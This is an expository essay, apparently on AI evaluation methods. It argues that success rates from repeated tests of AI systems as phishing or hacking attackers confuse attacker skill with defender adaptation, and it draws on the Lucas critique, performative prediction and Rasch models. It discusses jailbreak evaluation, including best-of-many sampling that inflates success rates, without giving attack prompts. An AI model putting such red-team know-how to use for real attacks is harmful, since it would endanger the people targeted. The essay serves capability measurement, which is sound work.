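# Measuring AI Attack Capability Against Defenders Who Adapt to the Test

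## What an attack success rate measures when the target learns

AI companies, government institutes and security firms measure the offensive capability of AI systems by testing how well they write phishing emails (fraudulent messages that lure the reader into clicking a link or giving up a password), persuade people, and break into computer networks. The result is usually the percentage of attacks that worked. Testers repeat the tests when a new system comes out, often on the same employees, AI model or network as before. By then the targets have changed, partly because of the earlier tests, so the new percentage reflects both the AI system's improvement and what the target learned.

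A hypothetical firm sends its 2,000 employees a simulated phishing email every quarter, written by the newest AI model available. In January about 200 of them (10%) click the link. In October, with a newer model, 160 (8%) click. The newer model may write worse emails. It may also matter that the people who clicked in January went straight to a training page, that the IT department added a warning banner to outside mail in the spring, and that some of the most careless clickers have since left. The two percentages alone don't show which of these explains the drop.

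That firm is invented, but Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) describes a real series of tests much like it. Since 2023, Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, has sent its customers' employees simulated phishing from successive AI systems and compared the results with those of its human red teams, specialists who attack their own side as an exercise. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the recipients had all trained on Hoxhunt's platform. Meanwhile, Hoxhunt moved from single prompts to an AI agent that it kept refining, so both the attacks and the recipients were changing.

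### The terms of the test

The attacker is the AI system whose offensive capability the tester wants to measure, or a person who serves as a comparison. The defender is the attacker's target, which may be a person, a workforce, another AI model, a piece of software, or a network. A round is one run of the test, after which the defender may change. The success rate is the share of attempts in a round that achieve the attacker's goal.

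In simulated phishing, the success rate is normally the click rate, which the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) defines as the number of people who clicked divided by the number who received the email. The guide defines the reporting rate as the number who alerted their organization divided by the same total. An employee who ignores the email counts as neither a click nor a report, so a workforce can get much better at reporting phishing without its click rate changing.

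A current-pair result is the outcome of testing the newest attacker against the defender as it is in that same round. The firm's January and October figures are both current-pair results. Workplace tests tend to produce this kind of result because nobody can return the staff to the state they were in last January.

### How earlier rounds change the defender

Defender adaptation is any change that earlier rounds cause in the defender. It can happen because individuals learn, someone repairs the system, or the people and machines that failed are no longer there.

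Phishing exercises are often meant to teach the people they test. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes the common practice of embedded training, in which an employee who clicks on the fake link immediately sees a page of instruction, on the theory that people learn best right after making a mistake. Evidence on how well this works is mixed. People who passed the test may learn too, since CREST's *phishing your staff*, guidance from a British research center on security threats, advises employers to give feedback to staff who report a suspicious message. People can also learn from the test itself, without any instruction. *The Phish Scale*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists resemblance to a previous exercise among the possible causes of a low click rate, and warns that such data can create "a false sense of security". This learning can even happen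 within a single round of testing. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) lists among its limitations that volunteers received several test messages within a few days and may have grown more cautious than in ordinary life.

Repairs can change a defender even if nobody learns anything. A vendor patches the flaw that the attacker used, or an administrator tightens the mail filter. Repairs spread slowly, though, so a tester who comes back early will find some machines patched and others not. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases, treats each round as one week and assumes that the software sector takes about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. Coverage grows by an equal step each week until every machine has the patch after nine rounds. In that model, four machines in nine have the patch four weeks after it ships. Real fleets probably take longer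 to patch fully, because 63 days is an average and some owners take much longer. The success rate in week four therefore depends heavily on which machines the attacker tries.

An attack success rate can fall without any learning or repair if the people most likely to be fooled are removed. In IT Brew's *how to address the repeat phishing simulation offender* (2024), Joshua Crumbaugh, who runs an anti-phishing company, describes very large US companies that dismiss anyone who fails three phishing tests. ITPro's *77% of security leaders say they'd fire staff who fall for phishing* covers a survey by the security vendor Arctic Wolf, in which that share was up from 66% in 2024 and more than six in ten IT leaders had changed or limited an employee's access after a phishing scam. It is easier to say one would fire people than to do it, so the 77% is a poor guide to how many are actually fired.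 But even uncommon removals can matter. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 employees in the invented firm click on half of the lures, and the other 1,900 click on 8%. If each employee receives one lure, the firm should expect about 202 clicks. If it replaces those 100 people with newcomers who resemble the rest, it should expect 160. That accounts for the entire drop from January to October, although the attacker's skill is unchanged and no employee has learned anything.

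Repeated exposure can also make a defender weaker. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues study habituation, a decreased response to repeated stimulation, as a threat to computer security warnings. Earlier research reviewed in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) suggests that employees who trust their company's protections may pay less attention. Contact with the attacker can also build trust, as it did over a week of conversation with an AI persona in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment on romance scams. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people trusted an AI adviser less after a run of misleading explanations that they had detected, and more after a run of correct ones. Some also worry that fake phishing sours relations between staff and employer and so reduces reporting in the long run, although CREST notes that researchers had not directly tested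 some of these claims. A tester therefore cannot assume that adaptation always hides the attacker's progress and add a few points to the success rate to compensate, because the correction might need to go the other way.

### The number obtained and the quantity wanted

A success rate describes what happened in one set of attempts, but people who quote it usually want to know something more general. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines that more general quantity for jailbreaking, the practice of getting an AI model to comply with a request it should refuse. The same reasoning applies to phishing and hacking. The paper borrows a distinction from statistics between the estimand, which is the quantity we want to know, and the estimate, which is the number the test produced. Here the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds across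 a defined population of cases. In the paper's medical comparison, 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor wants to know the survival rates for future patients.

To define the quantity being estimated, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a threat model that specifies the criteria for success, the distribution of goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions under which they work. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its probability. A larger sample doesn't help if either condition fails. For example, a firm that compared clicks in January with stolen passwords in October would be comparing different outcomes, however many people it tested.

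An attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another 31%. The experimenters had drawn 392 responses to each harmful request for the first method and let a scoring model pick the most promising one, but had drawn only one response for the second. If each try works with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, at least one of *K* tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at just 1% and 392 tries, that comes to 98%. By the same formula, an employee who falls for 5% of phishing emails has a 19% chance of falling for at least one of four. But the tries are not independent when the defender learns. The first email may make the employee warier or more careless, which changes the 5% chance for the second. A tester therefore has to measure the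 rate for four emails by sending four, rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

The rule for judging success matters just as much. Suppose a judge, human or automatic, recognizes a real success with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and mistakes a failure for a success with probability FPR (the false positive rate). If the real success probability is α, the expected score is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have an α of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. Repairs can also change the judge's error rates from one round to the next. If the firm installs a mail scanner that opens every link to inspect it, and the test software logs those visits as clicks, the recorded click rate will jump that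 quarter even though the staff became safer.

Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when an AI model is the target, the observed success rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Likewise, when the AI system is the attacker, a success rate estimates a probability for a particular combination of attacker, defender, number of attempts allowed and rule for judging success. NIST researchers applied the same idea in the Phish Scale, which rates how hard a phishing email is to detect. As Dawkins and Jacobs explain in their guide to the method, the rating combines a count of telltale cues, such as spelling errors or a disguised link, with how well the email's story fits its recipients, so a fake invoice that is obvious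 in the laboratory may be hard to spot in the accounts department.

Evaluators also need to state which population their estimate describes. NIST's *New Report*, on statistical models for AI evaluation, separates a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that evaluators often report one score without specifying which they mean. A phishing test is ambiguous in the same way about the defenders, since its result may describe only the 2,000 employees tested or office workers in general. The employees might be a fair sample of office workers in the first round, but they become less representative with each further round because most office workers elsewhere have not gone through the firm's tests.

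### Three questions, three defenders

A tester who runs another round of tests may want to know whether this attacker is stronger than the last one, how vulnerable this defender is today, or what will happen once the attacker is widely used. The tester needs a different defender to answer each question.

To learn whether the attacker is stronger, the tester has to keep the defender the same. With software, this can mean using a frozen defender, a copy kept in or restored to an earlier state. People cannot be restored this way, so the nearest substitute is a fresh sample of comparable people who have not taken part in any earlier round. The defender must also be moderately difficult to attack. Kaur shows that an attack that succeeds nine times in ten against safe and unsafe models alike provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe. Similarly, testing two attackers on a workforce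 that falls for nearly everything cannot show which is stronger. Even a valid ranking holds only for the defender used in the test. A full comparison would test every attacker against every defender, but the firm's quarterly series tests each attacker only against the workforce as it was that quarter.

Exposure today is a different matter, and here freezing the defender would be a mistake. The head of security wants to know about the October workforce with its banners, its training and its new hires, facing the attackers that are around in October. A current-pair result answers that directly, and adaptation is part of the answer. So is whoever is on duty during the attack. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, observe that conventional cyber ranges, replica networks built for practice attacks, contain vulnerable machines that sit idle while the attacker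 works. They ran the same scenarios with and without an AI defender that hardens the machines and responds to intrusions as they happen. The empty range is a reasonable place to compare attackers, but it would be a strange way to estimate the exposure of a company with a night shift. (A response during the attack belongs to the defender's behavior in that round. It becomes defender adaptation if its effects are still in place for the next one.)

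A test run before release cannot include the defenders an AI attacker will face once it is widely used. When thousands of people have the attacker, its targets will meet it regularly and change their habits, and vendors will fix the flaws it exploits. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, holds that a threat model has to consider how widespread access shifts the balance between offense and defense, including the cost of adopting the system and the resources on each side. Because this is so difficult, it recommends using a system's capability level as a proxy for risk. That proxy is workable, but it measures the attacker's strength rather than the effects of release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) asks release reviewers to do more, including stating what protection defenders can deploy and when. One of its examples is the clearinghouse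 that the White House announced on July 14, 2026, to verify software flaws found with AI and pass them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. If the clearinghouse works as planned, it will change what defenders can do after any pre-release test has ended.

Trials in real workplaces are more realistic, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some researchers recommend field-testing as a complement to evaluating the model alone. But a field trial before release still tests the attacker against people who have not had time to adapt to it. The tester could let defenders practice against the attacker for several rounds first, or model their response, and either approach would need a theory of how defenders will change. Economists faced the same problem when they used data gathered under one policy to predict the effects of another, a practice that Robert Lucas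 criticized in 1976.

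## The policy-invariance argument from macroeconomics

In the early 1970s, economists advised governments using large statistical models, which were sets of equations fitted to past figures on spending, investment, prices and employment. To predict what a tax cut would do, they put the new tax rates into the old equations. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this procedure would fail even if the equations fitted the past perfectly. The equations described how people behaved under the old policy, and people who understood the new one would behave differently.

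### The assumption that Lucas attacked

Lucas writes the standard model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x is whatever comes from outside it, such as tax rates, and ε is random disturbance. The remaining term, θ, is a list of numbers that describe how people respond, for example how much of an extra dollar households spend. Economists choose the form of F in advance and estimate θ from past data. A policy is a choice of the future path of x. To compare two policies, the economist runs both paths through the equation with the same θ.

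That comparison is valid only if θ stays the same whichever path the government picks. Lucas argued that θ comes from people's decision rules, which depend on what they expect. A household that receives a bonus, for example, must guess whether more will follow before deciding how much to spend. Holding θ fixed assumes that people's expectations stay the same even when a change in policy alters their future. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(g), where g stands for the settings of the policy rule, and said that economists need to estimate how θ varies with g.

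Forecasters already behaved as if θ moved. They rarely checked their equations against data from before 1947, although more data should always help if θ is fixed. They kept re-estimating the equations, and when recent forecasts had run too high, they lowered the next ones by the average error. Lucas saw nothing wrong with this, because it worked. To explain why, he borrowed a model from Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which θ takes a small random step every period. Next quarter's forecast can then be accurate, because θ has had little time to move, but the uncertainty about θ grows without limit the further ahead the forecast goes. Good short-term forecasts are therefore no evidence that a long-run policy simulation is reliable.

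### How a new income pattern changes spending

Lucas's clearest example is household spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, households spend a constant share *k* of their permanent income, the steady income they would value as much as the uncertain income they expect. Actual income has a lasting part that drifts from year to year and a transitory part that is gone the next year. Households see only the total. John Muth worked out their best forecast, a weighted average of past incomes in which each year counts λ times as much as the year after it. The latest year gets a weight of 1 − λ, the year before it (1 − λ)λ, and so on.

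The right value of λ depends on how much of the variation in income is lasting. If *r* is the variance of the yearly changes in the lasting part divided by the variance of the transitory part, then

λ = 1 + r/2 − √r × √(1 + r/4)

With *r* at 0.5, λ is 0.5, so households put half the weight on the latest year. If the transitory part becomes ten times as variable, *r* falls to 0.05 and λ rises to 0.8. Households then give the latest year a fifth of the weight, because a good year is more likely to be luck.

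Putting this forecast into Friedman's theory gives the equation that an economist would find in the data:

c(t) = k(1 − d) y(t) + kd(1 − λ) [y(t) + λy(t−1) + λ²y(t−2) + …] + u(t)

Here c is spending, y is income, d is the factor by which households discount next year's income, and u is random variation. Suppose *k* is 1, d is 0.95 and λ is 0.5. An unexpected extra $100 then raises spending that year by $5 plus $47.50, or $52.50. An economist who watched these households for decades could find this equation by trial and error, and it would forecast well.

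Suppose the government announces that it will add a random sum, averaging zero, to everyone's income each year. If this makes the transitory part ten times as variable, informed households move to a λ of 0.8 and spend only $24 of an extra $100, while the old equation still predicts $52.50. The equation gets average spending right because the payments average out to zero, but it predicts more than twice the actual immediate reaction to each one. This error will be just as large in twenty years.

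A constant payment produces a different error. If households learn that they will receive $100 every year from now on, their permanent income rises by $100 and their spending immediately rises by the same amount. The old equation predicts that spending will be $52.50 higher in the first year, $76.25 higher in the second and about $88 higher in the third. This error fades over time, but if the payment grows by 2% a year, the old equation's prediction settles at about 61% of the true effect.

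The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits affected firms' equipment purchases, assuming that firms expected every tax change to be permanent. But governments often intend investment credits to be temporary, so that firms will buy sooner. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that switching on a frequent but short-lived credit would raise the amount of capital firms want by about seven times as much as switching on a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5.

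The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls it a classic example of the fallacy because economists had thought governments could exploit it as a trade-off. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises unexpectedly, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown, in which case they should produce more, or whether all prices are rising. If both vary equally, sellers attribute half of the surprise to demand for their product. If the variance of general prices triples, they attribute only a quarter of it to demand, and the slope of the curve changes. Once sellers expect permanently higher inflation, it no longer surprises them and output returns to normal.

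### Haavelmo and Marschak

Lucas credited most of this argument to Frank Knight, Friedman and Muth, and pointed to earlier discussions by Jan Tinbergen and by Jacob Marschak, whose 1953 essay was about economic measurement for policy and prediction. Haavelmo had already named the problem *autonomy* in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch.

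Haavelmo illustrates autonomy with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure very precisely how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal, and can use the result to drive at a chosen speed. But this relation has little autonomy, because it holds only as long as every working part of the car stays the same. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, because they still describe some parts of the mechanism when other parts change.

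The same point holds for a system of equations. Suppose each equation describes one mechanism in the economy. An economist can solve them together to get new equations that express each outcome in terms of outside variables and fit the data just as well. If one mechanism then changes, the original equations for the other mechanisms still hold, but all of the solved ones may fail. The economist can't tell from the fit which kind of equation they have. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the mechanisms, according to Haavelmo.

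Haavelmo also distinguishes autonomy from persistence. A relation may hold for years only because nothing has happened to upset it, and a factor that could have a large effect will not show that effect in data where the factor hardly varies. For example, a firm that has shown the same warning banner on external email for ten years cannot learn the banner's effect from its own click rates. Even if those rates have been steady throughout, they may jump when the firm removes the banner.

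### Slow adaptation and announced rules

Lucas conceded that people usually adapt slowly, which is why forecasts for the next few quarters tend to hold up. But he rejected as "both false and misleading" some policy advisers' hope that they could therefore ignore the long run and rely on old equations for a short while after each policy change. Some policies change behavior immediately. For example, households that hear of an explicitly temporary tax surcharge keep spending at nearly the old rate, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps at once. Even when behavior changes slowly, the eventual harm still matters to the policy decision. Phillips curves had forecast the first phase of the inflation of the time reasonably well, but not the unfavorable shift in the curve that followed.

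If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, the public notices only gradually, perhaps mostly as increased noise, and nobody can predict how θ will change. Economists have some hope of predicting the response when the government announces a rule that people understand, because they can draw on past experience with other rules. Lucas claimed that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both have roughly the same idea of what policy to expect. He did not assume that people immediately understand every policy.

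### How much do people's responses change in practice?

Lucas gave theoretical reasons to expect θ to move, but did not measure how far policy had moved it. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) surveyed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's essay and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. It also tested UK money demand for super exogeneity, which means that a relation keeps the same coefficients when the process behind its explanatory variables changes. Money demand passed, as had many relations in other studies. Most papers that cite an argument never test it, so the survey is weaker evidence against the critique than the tests are. Still, the critique had spread through economics with little empirical evidence to support it.

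In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) examined why simple equations that used only past data, with no account of expectations, seemed to stay stable when US monetary policy changed. Estimates of how the central bank sets interest rates had shifted a great deal. In one set, the bank raised its rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987. Rudebusch simulated economies in which people looked ahead and the central bank switched rules, so that Lucas's argument was true by construction. Each sample had 120 quarters under each rule. Rudebusch then fitted the simple equations and applied a Chow test, a standard check for whether coefficients differ between two periods.

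The test rarely detected a change. Across 18 combinations of economy, rule change and equation, the median detection rate was 6%, compared with the 5% expected by chance alone, and the highest was 15.8%. When Rudebusch made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest rate rose to 45%. Low statistical power was only part of the reason for the low detection rates, since the coefficients themselves changed little. Rudebusch concluded that the critique is correct in theory but had modest importance for the policy changes that the United States had actually made. He warned that this might not hold for changes outside historical experience.

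Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, ran similar simulations with an economy in which a weak policy response to inflation allows self-fulfilling expectations. Changing the policy rule altered both the coefficients and the size of the random errors, but the usual Chow test assumes that the size of the errors is constant. The apparent stability may therefore be partly due to the test.

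This dispute is about how much people respond, and it should make testers of AI attackers wary of assuming either a large response or a negligible one. Defenders who should respond to a new attacker in theory may barely do so in practice. But Rudebusch had 240 observations per sample and knew exactly when the rule changed. A firm with eight quarterly phishing rounds could miss a large change in its employees' habits, and a new AI attacker may well fall outside those employees' experience.

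### Deep parameters that move

Lucas's followers tried to solve the problem by building models on "deep" parameters, such as people's tastes and available technology, which they expected to stay the same under any policy. Estrella and Fuhrer, in *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (2003), pointed out that few economists had checked this, and developed tests to do so. Rudebusch reports that they rejected stability for a model in which people look very far ahead, and that other researchers did the same for two more models of this kind. Some models built to survive the critique thus did worse on stability than the simple equations they were meant to replace.

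The economist David Glasner argues in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) that estimates of deep parameters depend on how close the economy was to equilibrium when the data were collected. Economists make these estimates by assuming that the economy is in equilibrium, with everyone's plans fitting together, so the estimates can mislead when its distance from equilibrium changes. Haavelmo had allowed for this in 1944 when he called autonomy a highly relative concept, since any set of relations may rest on a more basic one.

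Another objection concerns people's beliefs about future policy changes. Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed estimating people's underlying behavior under one rule and then simulating a different rule. Grossman (1984) explains in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley and two other economists showed this approach has the same flaw Lucas had criticized. It assumes that people expect the current rule to be permanent, even though the purpose of the exercise is to change it.

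Grossman's remedy is to separate the question of what would be happening if a different rule had always been in force from the question of what will happen if the rule changes now. His example is enrollment in engineering courses, which falls when the current cost rises but increases when students expect a higher cost later and hurry to enroll. If an extra $1,000 in current cost deters 10 students and an extra $1,000 in next year's expected cost brings 6 forward, then 4 fewer students would enroll each year in a world where the course had always cost $1,000 more. If the cost instead goes up by $1,000 today and students expect half of the increase to last, enrollment falls by 7. Similarly, a tester can ask how a workforce that had always lived with AI phishing would perform, or how the present workforce will perform next year.

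### Using the effects of surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, propose a way to predict the effects of a new rule without knowing the deep parameters. They start from policy shocks, which are surprise departures from the existing rule whose effects economists can estimate from data. An earlier method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha imitates a new rule by adding a shock every quarter, so the public is repeatedly surprised by changes that people would expect under a real rule.

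McKay and Wolf add up several shocks at a single date, including news about later changes, until the path of interest rates that people expect matches the path under the new rule. Suppose economists know the effect of a one-point rise today and the effect of announcing today a one-point rise for next quarter. They can predict the response to a rule that calls for one point now and half a point next quarter by adding the first effect to half of the second. In principle the method needs a separate shock for every future period, but McKay and Wolf had only two, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with gradual effects. They looked for the combination that came closest to the new rule. When they applied the method to a shock to investment, it reproduced several alternative rules quite accurately, though not one that held the interest rate fixed.

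The method requires two conditions. First, effects must scale and add up, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect. Second, policy must affect people's behavior only through the current and expected path of the interest rate, whatever the reason for that path. The second condition fails if the central bank knows something the public doesn't, because its decisions then also reveal information.

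A tester could borrow the idea by measuring how staff respond to a surprise wave of lures and, separately, to a credible warning that a wave will come next month. The tester would learn more about the effects of a release from these two results than from any number of surprise tests. However, the conditions look doubtful for attacks. A convincing fake shows its readers what attackers can now do, so they learn more from it than how many further lures to expect. There is also little reason to think that ten times as many lures would have ten times the effect on people's caution.

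### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem under the name *performative prediction*, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast invalidates itself because people react to it. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can allow for the reaction. If the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

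In this field θ stands for the settings of the predictive model that someone puts into use. It therefore plays the part of Lucas's policy, and people's responses appear in the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after the model θ goes into use. A good model has a low risk, meaning a low average error, but there are now two ways to define the best one. A *stable* model has the lowest risk on the data that it has itself brought about:

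θ_S minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

An *optimal* model has the lowest risk once people's reaction to each candidate counts as well:

θ_O minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ))

The stable choice can differ from the optimal one, as a made-up phishing case shows. An attacker can send fake invoices or fake payroll notices. Staff who are used to fake invoices fall for 5% of invoices and 4% of payroll notices. Staff who are used to fake payroll notices are less guarded, and fall for 9% of invoices and 8% of payroll notices. Invoices are the stable choice, because an attacker who sends them has no reason to switch. Payroll notices are optimal, because an attacker who keeps sending them succeeds 8% of the time instead of 5%. But an attacker who considers only how staff behave now will switch to invoices to get the 9% rate, which will fall to 5% once staff get used to them.

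Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model on the latest batch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which this settles down at a single stable model:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from its best settings, and β limits how much the slope of the error changes when the data change. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

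A traffic service that predicts the delay on a road can change that delay, because some drivers avoid the road when they see the prediction. Suppose the service's error is measured so that γ and β are both 1. The delay would be 30 minutes with no prediction, and each predicted minute shortens it by half a minute, so ε is 0.5. If the service predicts 30 minutes, the delay is 15. If it then predicts 15, the delay is 22.5. If it keeps predicting the most recent delay, the delay approaches 20 minutes, where it matches the prediction. But if each predicted minute shortened the delay by a minute and a half, a first prediction of 10 would lead to a delay of 15, then 7.5, then 18.75, with wider swings every time.

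If developers keep retraining an attacker on the latest defenders, its success rate may settle in the same way. A flat success rate would then not show that the defenders had stayed the same, because both sides could have changed a lot before reaching a stable point.

The distribution map depends only on the current model, so a given model always produces the same data. This describes employees poorly, because they remember last quarter's test. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which today's data also depend on yesterday's data. It also distinguishes effects on the people in the sample from effects on the wider population. In the worst case, the sample changes to fit the model's predictions while the population changes to contradict them. The paper uses German employment records from 1975 to 2017 to illustrate a trade-off for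 job centers that send people at risk of long unemployment to training courses. The more people the centers send, the weaker the guarantee that results from the sample hold for everyone else. Phishing tests that train the staff face the same trade-off.

### From economic policy to attack tests

The parts of the economic argument correspond to parts of an attack test as follows.

| Lucas's argument | Performative prediction | Attack test |
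|---|---|---|
| x, the path of policy | θ, the model in use | The attacks that defenders meet |
| g, the rule behind the policy | The procedure for retraining | The choice of attacker and the schedule of rounds |
| θ, people's responses | D(θ), the data that follow | Defenders' habits, such as how closely they check their mail |
| y, the state of the economy | Risk, the average error | The success rate |
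| Deep parameters | The map D itself | The attacker's skill and the way defenders learn |
| Simulating a new policy with the old θ | Treating D as constant | Using a success rate from before release to predict success afterwards |

The argument applies best to people whose habits depend on the attacks they expect. Employees who rarely see a convincing fake have little reason to check every sender, and a 10% click rate in January partly reflects that. If convincing fakes become common, employees have more reason to check, and the January figure will overstate how many of them the attacker fools. They may also become careful before the next lure arrives if the firm announces that it will dismiss anyone who fails three tests, much as households respond at once to a temporary tax.

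*Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique* (Marcellino and Salmon, 2001) gives a short version of the critique that shows how a tester could go wrong. People respond to the policy they expect next period, and they base that expectation on this period's policy and on how long such policies usually last. The measured response to this period's policy is therefore people's sensitivity to what they expect multiplied by the policy's persistence. Suppose that staff check an extra 1% of their mail for every additional phishing email they expect next month, and ten extra phishing emails arrive this month. If such waves normally shrink to a fifth of their size within a month, staff expect two extra next month and check an extra 2% of their mail. If AI makes the waves last longer, so that nine-tenths remain after a month, staff expect nine extra and check an extra 9%. Staff are no more sensitive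 to expected attacks than before, but a tester who relied on the old pattern would still predict 2%.

Marcellino and Salmon think Lucas's argument often fails, because people may follow robust rules, which work tolerably well under many policies and don't need revising when the policy changes. For example, an accountant might phone the supplier to confirm every change of bank details, whether fakes are rare or common. The success rate of fake payment requests against that accountant should stay about the same after a release, unless attackers find a way around the phone call.

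The argument fits software less well, because a fixed piece of software has no expectations. An unchanged copy will respond to the same attack the same way in October as in January, so its sensitivity, in the terms of performative prediction, is zero. But the people who maintain the software do have expectations, and they may first repair the flaws they expect attackers to use. A live network together with its administrators can therefore behave more like Lucas's households than like a frozen defender.

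Much human learning is also backward-looking. An employee may grow warier only after a lure has caught them, just as people in the experiment on AI advisers trusted the adviser less after they had detected misleading explanations. Lucas's argument has much less force when people learn this way. In the purely backward-looking version of Rudebusch's economy, the coefficients are the same under every policy rule. Similarly, if each lure always adds the same amount of caution, a tester who has measured that amount can predict the effect of a new schedule of lures. The success rate will still change from round to round, even though people keep learning in the same way. The tester therefore needs a record of the lures each defender has already seen, but doesn't have to guess what the defender expects.

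The dismissal of frequent clickers has no counterpart in Lucas's spending example, where the same households stay in the economy throughout.

Tax rates are public, so an economist who sees spending change at least knows what the policy was. The tester has no such record of the attacker's skill, because that is what the test is supposed to measure.

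## Why one series of results cannot separate attack from defence

A success rate reflects only the gap between the attacker's strength and the defender's resistance. If both change between rounds, many combinations of changes would produce the same series of results. More data of the same kind will not show which combination occurred.

### The gap between strength and resistance

Let *p* be the probability that an attack succeeds, *a* the attacker's strength and *d* the defender's resistance. A simple model of the test is

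logit *p* = *a* − *d*

The logit, or log-odds, of *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A success rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 40% has a logit of −0.41, and 20% has a logit of −1.39. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Exam researchers use the same formula, the Rasch model, in which *a* is a student's ability and *d* is the difficulty of a question. As *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to both leaves the probability of a correct answer unchanged. The same is true in every round of an attack test. If the attacker's strength in round *t* is *a*(*t*) and the defender's resistance is *d*(*t*), then for any number *c*(*t*),

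[*a*(*t*) + *c*(*t*)] − [*d*(*t*) + *c*(*t*)] = *a*(*t*) − *d*(*t*)

This proves that current-pair results cannot determine attacker strength or resistance. Because *c*(*t*) can differ from round to round, a tester can assume any history of attacker strength and find a history of resistance that fits the results exactly. After ten rounds, the tester has ten results for twenty unknowns. Sending more emails in each round makes the estimate of each gap more precise, but it doesn't separate strength from resistance.

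At the invented firm from the first section, clicks fell from 10% in January to 8% in October, so the gap (the attacker's strength minus the staff's resistance) fell by about 0.25. The attacker may have gained 1 while the staff gained 1.25, or the attacker may have lost 0.25 while the staff stayed the same. The firm knows how much the gap changed, but not how much the attacker or the staff changed.

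If *c* were the same in every round, it wouldn't matter, because it would only move the scale's zero point. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) explains that the zero point has little practical importance when researchers fit one model to everyone, but becomes crucial when they compare separate groups. In a series of current pairs, each round has its own zero point, so the tester cannot compare October's attacker with January's.

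### Three histories behind the same two results

Suppose a tester runs two rounds and gets a success rate of 40% both times. The table gives three invented histories consistent with these results. It includes the two pairings the tester did not run: the old attacker against the new defender and the new attacker against the old defender.

| Pairing | Both sides improved | Attacker changed tactics | Nothing changed |
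|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacker, old defender | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Old attacker, new defender | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| New attacker, old defender | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| New attacker, new defender | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If both sides improved, the series stayed flat despite a lot of progress. In that case, the new attacker succeeds 25 percentage points more often than the old one against the old defender, and 20 points more often against the new defender, but the defender's learning offset these gains.

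If the attacker changed tactics, the new attacker is no better than the old one against January's staff but 20 points better against October's. This could happen if the staff had learned to spot fake invoices and the new attacker sent fake payroll notices, which untrained staff fall for just as often. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one thing depends on the state of another. No single number therefore describes how much stronger the new attacker is, and the average of 10 points is wrong for both groups of staff.

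### Percentage points and log-odds

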